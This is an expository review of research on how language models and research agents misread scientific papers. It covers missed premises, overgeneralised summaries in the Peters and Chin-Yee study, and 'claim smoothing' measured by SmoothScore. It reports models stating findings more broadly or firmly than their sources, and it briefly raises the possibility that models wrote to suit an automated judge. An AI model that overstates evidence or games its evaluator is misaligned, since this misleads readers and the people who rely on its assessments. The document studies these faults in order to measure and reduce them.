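Suppose a conclusion depends on six premises and a model recovers each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model recovers all six about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so about one conclusion in four would lack at least one premise. To recover all six 95% of the time, the model would need to recover each one about 99.1% of the time.

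Independence is only an approximation, because one cause can remove several premises at once. For example, a converter that loses a table loses every premise in it. All six premises are present 95% of the time if failures always coincide and 70% of the time if no two ever coincide, so the independent case, at 74%, is close to the worst.

Real errors cluster. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, each result consisted of four or six numbers, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got 86% of the individual numbers right. If the errors had been independent, only about 53% of the results would have been completely correct, but 85% were. This suggests that Codex usually either captured a whole result or missed it.

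When errors cluster, the average looks better, but a single study can contain most of them. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes a system that missed 29 records about one class of drug compounds, 24 of them from a single paper. The remaining errors were often measurements assigned to the wrong time.

The 95% in the calculation is also a simplification, since a sample size in the abstract is easier to recover than an unstated assumption. Even an answer that contains all six premises can attach one to the wrong result, as OpenHands did with the deaths in SELECT2.

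### Several passes and fixed tables

Reading a paper more than once can help a model find more of the relevant material. In CLAIM-BENCH, LLaMA's recall in a single pass fell from about 0.60 on papers under 15,000 tokens to about 0.40 on those of 20,000 or more. When it searched for each claim's evidence separately, recall stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. Javaji and colleagues give different recall figures in different parts of their paper, so the contrast between prompts is more informative than the exact values. The extra searches also produced more links between claims and evidence, 659 instead of 145 for LLaMA, and often took over 20 minutes.

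The intercropping study found the opposite. Lu and colleagues asked six open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, to fill in 42 fields for every experimental comparison in 90 papers. They compared a single prompt with two more elaborate methods. In one, the model tagged the relevant text and then built its records from it. In the other, several agents planned the work, labelled evidence and refined the records. The single prompt scored highest with all six models, though its best score was only 0.577 out of 1.

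The single prompt led partly because the other methods more often produced no usable output and got no credit for those papers. On papers where all three methods produced usable output, the single prompt won with four of the six models. Lu and colleagues then read the outputs for eight papers. The tagging method sometimes lost context that lay outside the tagged passages. The agents carried early mistakes forward, and they produced fifteen records for a paper with two real ones.

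The two studies may differ because their later passes had access to different text. In CLAIM-BENCH, the model could reread the whole paper when it looked for evidence. In the intercropping study, the tagging method's second step worked from an extract, so it could not recover what the first step had left out. A single pass can be enough for a well-defined task. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), for example, reports high accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on 30 materials science papers, though results were weaker for data in figures.

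Models generally do better when they read several papers separately. When Tan and D'Souza supplied one paper at a time instead of all the papers in a field together, average F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.24 to 0.28 for GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 was better at single facts about a study's setting when it had all the papers at once.

MetaRigor, a system by Xie and colleagues, uses a table fixed in advance, with a slot for every result a review needs. Each slot is defined by the comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of the analysis. The model must decide whether a number from the paper matches the slot, but may leave the question unresolved. The system also gives the model explicit rules about which facts it may use, and rejects numbers without a valid location in the source.

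| System, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | F1 for complete results |
|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 0.863 |
| MetaRigor without the explicit rules | 0.816 |
| Codex | 0.846 |
| OpenHands | 0.749 |

The explicit rules added nearly 5 points out of 100, but MetaRigor beat Codex by less than 2. All the systems received the list of slots, so the comparison does not measure how much the list helped. It could have helped a lot. Tan and D'Souza's models had to find out which results each paper contained and did far worse, although the papers, models and scoring also differed.

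With GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model, MetaRigor's F1 was 0.791 and Codex's was 0.748. MetaRigor's precision rose from 85% to 93%, but its recall fell from 87% to 69%, so it left out almost a third of what the papers reported.

The puzzles by Zeevi and colleagues are a cleaner test of whether organising the evidence first helps, because only the instructions changed, not the reports. Asking the model to put the evidence into a suitable formal structure before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 65% to 88% and Claude Opus 5's from 27% to 44%. Claude Opus 5 reached 92% only when the prompt also stated how the experiments were paired.

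## Conclusions broader than the study

Overgeneralisation means stating a result for a wider group, period or use than the source does. A model can do this even when it matches the result with the right participants, time and analysis. It can happen with a single short source and no misread numbers, because changing a few words is enough. The broader sentence is often shorter and easier to read, so the change can look like good editing.

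### Three changes in wording

In the made-up blood-pressure trial, a careful report of the positive result would be "Among the 140 participants who completed treatment, systolic blood pressure was 4 mmHg lower with the drug at 12 weeks."

When a model summarises a trial, it can replace the specific group studied with a whole category, as in "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults." Linguists call this kind of sentence a generic. It is in the present tense and has no word like "some", "most" or "140" to show how much of the category it covers. A reader could think the drug works in nearly all older adults, or only in enough of them to change the average. The trial in this example supports neither reading, because it excluded people with kidney disease and found no difference across all 180 participants.

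Changing the past tense to the present can also widen a result. Rewriting "blood pressure was lower among people who completed treatment" as "blood pressure is lower among people who complete treatment" implies that what happened in one trial would happen again.

The model can also turn a description of a trial's results into a recommendation that the results do not justify, such as "Doctors should consider the drug for older patients".

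A language model's summary can state a broader conclusion than the study did. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial's abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

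Other changes are much milder. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison with people who had no surgery. The study still counts this as overgeneralisation.

### How the study measured it

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They began in early 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

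Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full articles. The 200 abstracts came half from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 full articles were all clinical studies. For the abstracts, the team used three prompts:

- the simple prompt asked only for a summary
- the systematic prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research
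- the accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies

Two experts then labelled every source and summary. They called a text "generalised" if at least one of its claims about results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them independently. Agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

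The experts did not judge whether a broad claim was true or justified. The study's main score is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised sources.

### Summaries of abstracts

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of them were.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
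| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not run | not run |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not run | not run |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not run | not run |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not run | not run |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Twenty of the study's abstracts were already generalised. Subtracting these gives its best-known result, that ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The highest possible rate was therefore 80%. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of the 80 restricted abstracts.

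Models also sometimes narrowed a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee note that this was far rarer, but only 20 abstracts could be narrowed, compared with 80 that could be broadened. With the simple prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 (18%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 (15%), so it showed little bias in either direction. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89% of the 80 and narrowed 10% of the 20.

The Claude models had the lowest rates overall, and none of the three differed significantly from the abstracts. But the number of generalised summaries rose from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 for Claude 3.5 and 40 for Claude 3.7. ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six models the study lists as overgeneralising, had 41. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. Neither is below the study's corrected threshold of 0.025.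 The data therefore give little reason to recommend Claude 3.7 over ChatGPT-4.5.

The results also only partly support the claim that newer models are worse. Within the GPT family, the count rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with the newest model, ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this model did better because it was still a research preview and might not yet have had all its training in pleasing users, but they did not test this explanation.

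Nearly all the broadening the study found in abstracts was in the medical ones. Of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals, 88 were already generalised, which left little to broaden. With the simple prompt, the four older models' scores on these abstracts ranged from −5 to +3. The six newer models summarised only the medical abstracts.

### Prompts and temperature

The study reports many of its comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For ChatGPT-4o, the share of generalised texts slightly more than tripled, from 20% in the abstracts to 65% in the summaries, while the odds rose about sevenfold, from 0.25 to 1.86.

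Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader. Across the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.90 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions nearly doubled, from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall.

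Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to ironic rebound, in which people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of it more. A simpler possible explanation is that the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries. One broad claim was enough to make a whole summary count as generalised, so longer summaries had more chances to include one, and the regressions did not adjust for length.

The result may not apply to more specific instructions either. The accuracy prompt did not mention populations, tense or recommendations. By contrast, one prompt in *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a test of how models handle uncertain diagnoses in medical notes, tells the model not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

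Lowering the temperature made generalised conclusions less likely, unlike the accuracy prompt, which made them more likely. In 400 summaries of abstracts at temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Roig found that temperature 0 can lead models to invent more answers to unanswerable questions, but that is a different error, so both results can be right. Many chat websites do not let users change the temperature.

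### Summaries of full articles

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could also compare the models' summaries with human ones, because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published an expert's summary of each of the 100 studies. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo summarised every article four times, once through the API and three times through the ChatGPT website, where it was called ChatGPT-4.

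The table gives the odds ratios for a generalised conclusion.

| Summaries | Compared with the articles | Compared with the experts' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM Journal Watch* experts | 1.3 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, programmers' interface | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, three runs | 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0 | 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 24 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 41 | 29 |
| All model summaries | 6.72 | 4.85 |

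The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The combined figure of 4.85 (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) covers models that performed very differently. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of the 600 summaries, and the two newer models did much worse than it did. The comparison included no Claude model, so the advice to use Claude for scientific summaries is based only on abstracts.

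The paper's abstract incorrectly interprets an odds ratio of 4.85 as meaning that the models were nearly five times as likely to generalise. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, that ratio would imply about 68% of the models' summaries, a little over twice the share.

News coverage broadened the result further. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries, none of them by Llama.

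The experts are also unusually careful. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that specialists writing for doctors may generalise less than university press offices, which have reasons to promote their research. The comparison shows that these models generalised more than the writers of one medical digest, but not how they compare with science writers in general.

### When a broader claim is justified

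A generic statement can be correct even when it has many exceptions. People accept "lions have manes" although most lionesses have none, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do. Yet they reject "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians. In science, "statins reduce cardiovascular events" can be a fair summary of many trials.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified and that readers need to know what a result means beyond the people studied. But they argue that a summary of a text should keep that text's scope. The researchers who wrote the text may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

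In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch objects that this standard is too narrow. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, while discussion sections often go well beyond the results. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. In Grawitch's view, the study shows that models drift from the wording of abstracts, but not whether that drift is exaggeration or reasonable inference.

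The objection is right about the score, which counts the summaries about dulaglutide and weight-loss surgery as equal failures. But cautious abstracts can't explain the whole result, because the models also generalised more than the full articles did. A summary's purpose does not by itself justify a broader claim either. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a framework for evaluating summaries of clinical trials, sets different criteria for doctors, patients and insurers, but even its criteria for patients, who need the plainest language, rule out unsupported claims.

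The reply by Peters and Chin-Yee is more persuasive for synthesis. If a summary says only that "the drug lowers blood pressure in older adults", the reader can't tell that the result applied to the 140 people who completed treatment. If the summary keeps that detail, the reader can still generalise when other evidence justifies it.

The study's treatment of tense is a more serious problem. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee report each kind of change separately, for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of broadened summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 200 abstracts, and 41 of its summaries changed tense.

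The match follows largely from the definitions. A generic is always in the present tense, so any summary with a generic has a present-tense claim. In practice, the main score therefore measures whether a summary uses the present tense. A summary that reported the 140 completers, the 12 weeks and the 4 mmHg would still count as generalised if it used "is" instead of "was".

Added recommendations, potentially the most harmful change, were rare. They appeared in at most 5% of the older models' summaries in every condition, and these models removed recommendations about as often as they added them. The definition of a recommendation was also broad enough to include DeepSeek calling a procedure for people at risk of losing a limb "a safe and effective treatment option", when the abstract said it "was safe and could be performed successfully".

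### How people and models read generics

Whether tense matters depends partly on how readers interpret it. Both researchers were on a later team that tested this in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

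The participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They rated from 1 to 5 how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 runs each.

Overall, readers rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged ones 0.30 points lower. So tense has a modest effect on how broadly readers interpret a claim. The past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Readers also found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, so careful wording need not make a result less convincing.

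The groups differed more in how they rated the generics themselves. The table gives their ratings relative to those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely the generic applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist may intend a generic statement more narrowly than the public understands it. Both models rated such statements as even broader than the public did.

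### Whether this explains the habit

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are, but their data give this explanation only limited support. The models also rated the past-tense versions highly. They rated claims as applying more widely than laypeople did, and this gap was larger for the past tense than for generics, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek. They also rated claims as more credible than laypeople did, by about the same amount for both wordings. A tendency to overrate every scientific claim does not explain why a model would replace one wording with another.

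The survey also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs and "this study suggests" in 48%. DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4%, although it had rated generics as more widely applicable than any other group had. Among people who made a choice, 6% preferred the generic and 64% preferred "this study suggests".

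DeepSeek's answers also show that a model's stated preference may reveal little about the summaries it writes. The version in the 2025 study broadened many abstracts, whereas the later version almost never chose a generic sentence from a list of four. The newer model may have improved, or choosing a sentence may be too different from writing a summary. Peters and colleagues say that their data can't establish what causes the differences in interpretation.

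Another possibility is that the models rate a claim by whether they have learned that it is true. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge everyday generics such as "ducks lay eggs". Whether a model accepted a generic depended, as it does for people, on how common the property was and how well it distinguished the category. But the most important factor was whether the model judged the statement to be factually true, and much of the other factors' influence came through that judgement.

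If scientific claims work the same way, a model might write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" after reading one trial because many other texts in its training data support the claim. In the survey, DeepSeek often cited established knowledge to justify its ratings. For a well-studied drug, the broad claim may be true even though the one trial does not establish it. For a new drug, a model might generalise from what it has learned about similar drugs. Abassy and colleagues did not test scientific findings, so this remains a hypothesis.

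Two further explanations concern training. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* quotes Chin-Yee's suggestion that models pick up broad claims from their training texts, since scientists often generalise too. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. ChatGPT-5's stated reasons for choosing the generic, that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use, fit Peters's explanation, though a model's account of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused it.

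Training texts alone probably can't explain all of the overgeneralisation. LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet presumably learned from much of the same scientific writing, yet when given the simple prompt and the same 100 abstracts, LLaMA produced 89 generalised summaries and Claude produced 31. Differences in later training are a more likely cause, though neither study isolated their effect.

### Evidence on later models

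All ten models in the 2025 study are now old, and there is little evidence about their successors. Grawitch gave the study to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same three prompts, and their responses did not reliably contain the generalisations. Grawitch describes this result as anecdotal. The test used only one paper, and that paper's subject, overgeneralisation, may have prompted more careful wording. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics in the survey, which suggests that newer models may still overgeneralise, but the survey did not ask it to summarise anything.

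Peters and Chin-Yee propose their method as a benchmark for future models. A repeat of the study would be more informative if it adjusted for length and scored omitted populations, changes of tense and added recommendations separately. It would also assess accuracy better if experts judged whether each broader claim was justified.

Such a test should give old and new models the same abstracts, because scientific writing is changing too. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. If newer abstracts make firmer claims, a model could appear more faithful to them without writing more cautiously.

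The past tense may also help less than its role in the study suggests. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make models report results in the past tense, which would lower the study's score almost by definition. But laypeople in the later survey interpreted past-tense claims much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A past-tense sentence such as "The drug lowered blood pressure in older adults" also omits that the result applies only to participants who completed the trial.

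## Firm conclusions from mixed evidence across papers

A model that draws on several papers has to report where they disagree, as well as what each one found.

Suppose four more teams test the drug from the made-up blood-pressure trial. Two find lower pressure across everyone assigned to the drug, one finds a drop only in people on a low-salt diet, and one finds no effect. A model could then write "Trials show that the drug lowers blood pressure" and cite four of the five trials. Each of the four contains a result that fits the sentence, but only two of the five trials found a benefit across everyone assigned to the drug. The reader also wouldn't know that one trial found no effect.

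Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this error smoothing. They define a smoothed claim as a conclusion that draws on several pieces of evidence but is stronger or broader than they warrant. Some of that evidence must support at least part of the conclusion, which distinguishes smoothing from invention.

### Three patterns

When they read the smoothed claims, Singha Roy and colleagues found three recurring patterns. Most of their examples come from reports on artificial intelligence.

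Unsupported composition means joining separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report discussed three ways to make a large model run faster: discarding duplicate parts of the input, using only some of the network for each piece of input, and stopping the calculation early. It concluded that using all three "ensures" that very large models stay fast. The cited documents showed that each method could save computation in particular settings, but none tested the three together. Each method also adds some computation, so the combined savings may be less than the sum of the separate ones.

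Scope expansion means dropping the conditions under which a result holds, as also happens in overgeneralised summaries of single papers. In some comparisons, vision transformers, a type of image-recognition model, performed well with less computation for their initial training. In one report, this became a general claim that these models need "substantially fewer parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are "less prone to overfitting" (learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones). According to the cited evidence, they often have at least as many parameters as competing models, and they can overfit more when training data are scarce.

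Premature closure is the error of presenting an open problem as solved. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, but the training suffers because patients differ between hospitals. One report stated that adding a technique called distillation "fundamentally resolves" this problem while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited research supports only the claim that distillation reduces the problem. Performance still falls as the hospitals' data become more different, and attacks on privacy remain possible.

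A claim can fit more than one pattern. Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote that a car can combine satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping, so that a fake satellite signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". The team lists this as unsupported composition, but the wording also presents the question as settled. The studies found that the combination often detects fake signals, but that it has known failures and delays.

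The wording of the question also seems to matter. When asked which of two methods is more promising, the model may drop qualifications to justify its choice. A request for an overview can lead it to merge many results into one statement. The team noticed both tendencies while reading the reports but did not measure them.

### How SmoothScore works

To measure smoothing, the team built a program called SmoothScore. Among the questions it used was which of two designs for combining text and images looked more promising. One design turns images into tokens, much like words. The other builds on diffusion, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered that image tokens appeared more promising. SmoothScore processes such an answer in five steps:

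1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight. It copies each one whole, with any hedge or exception in the same or a neighbouring sentence.
2. Two agents read the full text of every document that the report cites. One collects passages that support the claim, and the other, the sceptic, collects passages that contradict or limit it.
3. A model lists the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss, such as image quality, and merges duplicates.
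4. A model files each passage under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it supports.
5. A model judge reads the question, the claim and the sorted evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

The sceptic matters because the same document can contain evidence for and against a claim. Luna had cited the paper on Emu3, a system that uses image tokens. In that paper, people rated Emu3 above SDXL, a diffusion system, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. In other cited papers, diffusion or mixed designs improved faster with size or needed less computation. The judge gave Luna's claim a 4.

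The score depends on the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the certainty, but keep the direction |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more, and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or 5.

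The judge is instructed not to count passages, because the number on each side is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. One claim was that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 passages in favour and 77 against. The claim still scored 2, because most of the objections showed that the method does not work everywhere, which does not contradict the prediction.

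### Results for seven systems

The team tested seven systems. Four were general models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others were Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST.

The 125 questions came from four existing datasets. ResearcherBench supplied 65 on current AI research, and ScholarQA-CS2 supplied 25 written by experts. The team took 18 from DeepResearch Bench II and 17 from ResearchRubrics, keeping only open-ended questions that required synthesising the literature. The systems wrote 868 reports, which yielded 5,674 claims. The table gives the share of claims that scored 3 or more, and its last column shows the range of severe smoothing across the datasets.

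| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 7–13% |
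| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 22–35% |

The reports contained many claims that were too firm. Most of the flagged claims scored 3, which means their main point was defensible but lacked an important qualification. Scores of 5, which mark baseless claims, were rare. They reached 7% for QUEST on one dataset and 3% for DR Tulu on another, and never exceeded 2% for the other five systems.

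Gemini cited the most documents, averaging 31 to 49 per report, compared with 9 to 20 for Luna and Sol, but citing more sources does not seem to cause the smoothing. Within each system, reports with more citations contained hardly any more smoothing, and QUEST smoothed heavily with only about ten documents per report. Longer reports from the same system contained slightly more smoothing.

### How reliable the scores are

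Two members of the team scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them. One of them agreed with 62% of the judge's flags, also giving those claims a score of 3 or more. If the same proportion held for Sonnet 5 on ResearcherBench, its 60% would fall to about 37%, though a person would also flag some claims that the judge had passed.

The two human annotators often disagreed too, giving identical scores to 58% of the claims, though they came within one point on 96%. The judge matched the first annotator exactly on 56% and came within one point on 93%, so it was about as close to the first annotator as the second was. But the line between a missing caveat and a missing qualification is partly a matter of opinion.

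The measured size of the problem also depends on the judge. The table gives the average scores for the 73 claims, which came from three systems.

| Scored by | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5, the judge in the main results | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

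The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the annotator and the three model judges all put the systems in the same order but differed on how far apart they were. The gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research was 0.75 points for the annotator, 1.33 for GPT-5, and wider still for the judges from Google and Anthropic. GPT-5 comes from the same company as Luna, but bias towards its own family can't fully explain the larger gap, because the other two models exaggerated it too.

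Another reason for caution about the percentages is that the judge is given a claim and the hedges close to it, but not the rest of the report. A report that states its conclusion on page one and its limitations on page six gets no credit for the limitations. That may be fair to readers who stop at page one, but it could count against long reports such as Gemini's.

The evidence that SmoothScore collects was more useful in a separate test. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their ResearcherBench reports, and GPT-5 graded the results against the dataset's own criteria. Revising without new material raised the grades by 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet. Revising with the full cited documents raised them by 4.1 and 9.7 points, and revising with the passages SmoothScore extracted raised them by 4.4 and 12.0. The passages were a tenth as long as the documents for Luna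 and a fifth as long for Sonnet.

### What the agents had read

An agent can't report a limitation it hasn't seen. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page it had opened. For the rest, it relied on search snippets, typically about 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of its 1,458 cited documents. That figure may understate how much it read, because Anthropic's search tool encrypts its results, so the amount of text Sonnet received from unopened pages could not be measured.

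An agent may open a page without reading it directly. QUEST visited 74% of the documents it cited on ResearcherBench, but a second model read each page and returned only extracts relevant to QUEST's stated purpose. The extracts could leave out a limitation unrelated to that purpose, as a subagent's notes could.

Snippets often come from abstracts, which tend to state results more firmly than the full papers do. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals claimed the main result. In six of the journals, the rating was lowest for the discussion section, where researchers usually explain a result's limitations. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. The study used one model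 and articles from one publisher, but it suggests that an agent can take its firm tone from the part of the paper it saw.

To find out whether fuller reading helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again for 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In some runs, the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited and could not search the web. In some, the prompt also included calibration instructions, which told the model to:

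- state the setting in which a result was shown
- say where sources disagree
- avoid combining findings into something stronger than the sources establish
- avoid conclusive language unless the sources warrant it

The table gives the share of materially smoothed claims.

| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
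| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

For Luna, the instructions alone removed about 4 percentage points and the documents alone 6, but together they removed 17. For Sonnet, the separate reductions were 17 and 10 points, and the combined reduction was 36. The combination probably works better because a model can state a study's conditions only if it is told to and has the text that describes them. The improved reports were also longer than the originals, so the reductions did not come from writing less.

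Even with full documents, Sonnet smoothed over mixed evidence far more than Luna did with web search alone, so access to full documents does not explain the difference between the two models. Something else, perhaps their training, makes Sonnet write more firmly than Luna from the same kind of evidence.

The rewritten claims were better calibrated. For example, on how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, Luna first wrote that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources also contained successful methods that freeze parts of the network. With the documents and instructions, Luna recommended protecting old knowledge and listed freezing as one way to do it. The score improved from 4 to 1.

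Combining the documents with the instructions did not improve every claim. When Luna was asked to compare LIMO and s1, two papers on training reasoning models, it first wrote that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", which scored 4. With the documents alone, it wrote that the two teams had tested their models differently, so LIMO's higher benchmark results did not prove that it was better. That version scored 1. With the instructions as well, Luna called LIMO the more explanatory paper, and the score rose to 3.

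The instructions describe almost exactly the faults that the judge checks for, so some of the gain may come from the models writing to suit the judge. The team did not report human scores for the new reports. Still, a reduction of more than half in both models is large, and readers of science would want reports to follow these instructions anyway.

In another experiment, instructions made almost no difference even when the models had the conflicting text. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models web passages that disagreed about 100 topics and asked for a short report on each. They checked every claim in the reports against each passage separately, then counted the claims that at least one passage supported and at least one contradicted. These made up 51% to 54% of claims with a plain prompt, and 50% to 56% with detailed rules about hedging and naming disagreements.

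The scoring may explain much of the difference. If a model follows the rules and writes "One source recommends the design, and another advises against it," a program that splits this sentence into two claims finds a passage against each, so a balanced report can score badly. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. SmoothScore keeps such a sentence whole. The models in the ConflictScore test (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B) were also smaller or older than Luna and Sonnet 5, and web opinions are harder to reconcile than experiments with stated conditions.

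### Weighing the papers

A model has to weigh papers against one another to state a consensus, and researchers doubted early on that models did this. A model that weighs evidence properly should change its conclusion when the evidence changes, but not when only the order of the papers changes. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez et al., 2023) tested this with film reviews and with clinical trials from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. Many of the models changed their conclusions when the inputs were in a different order.

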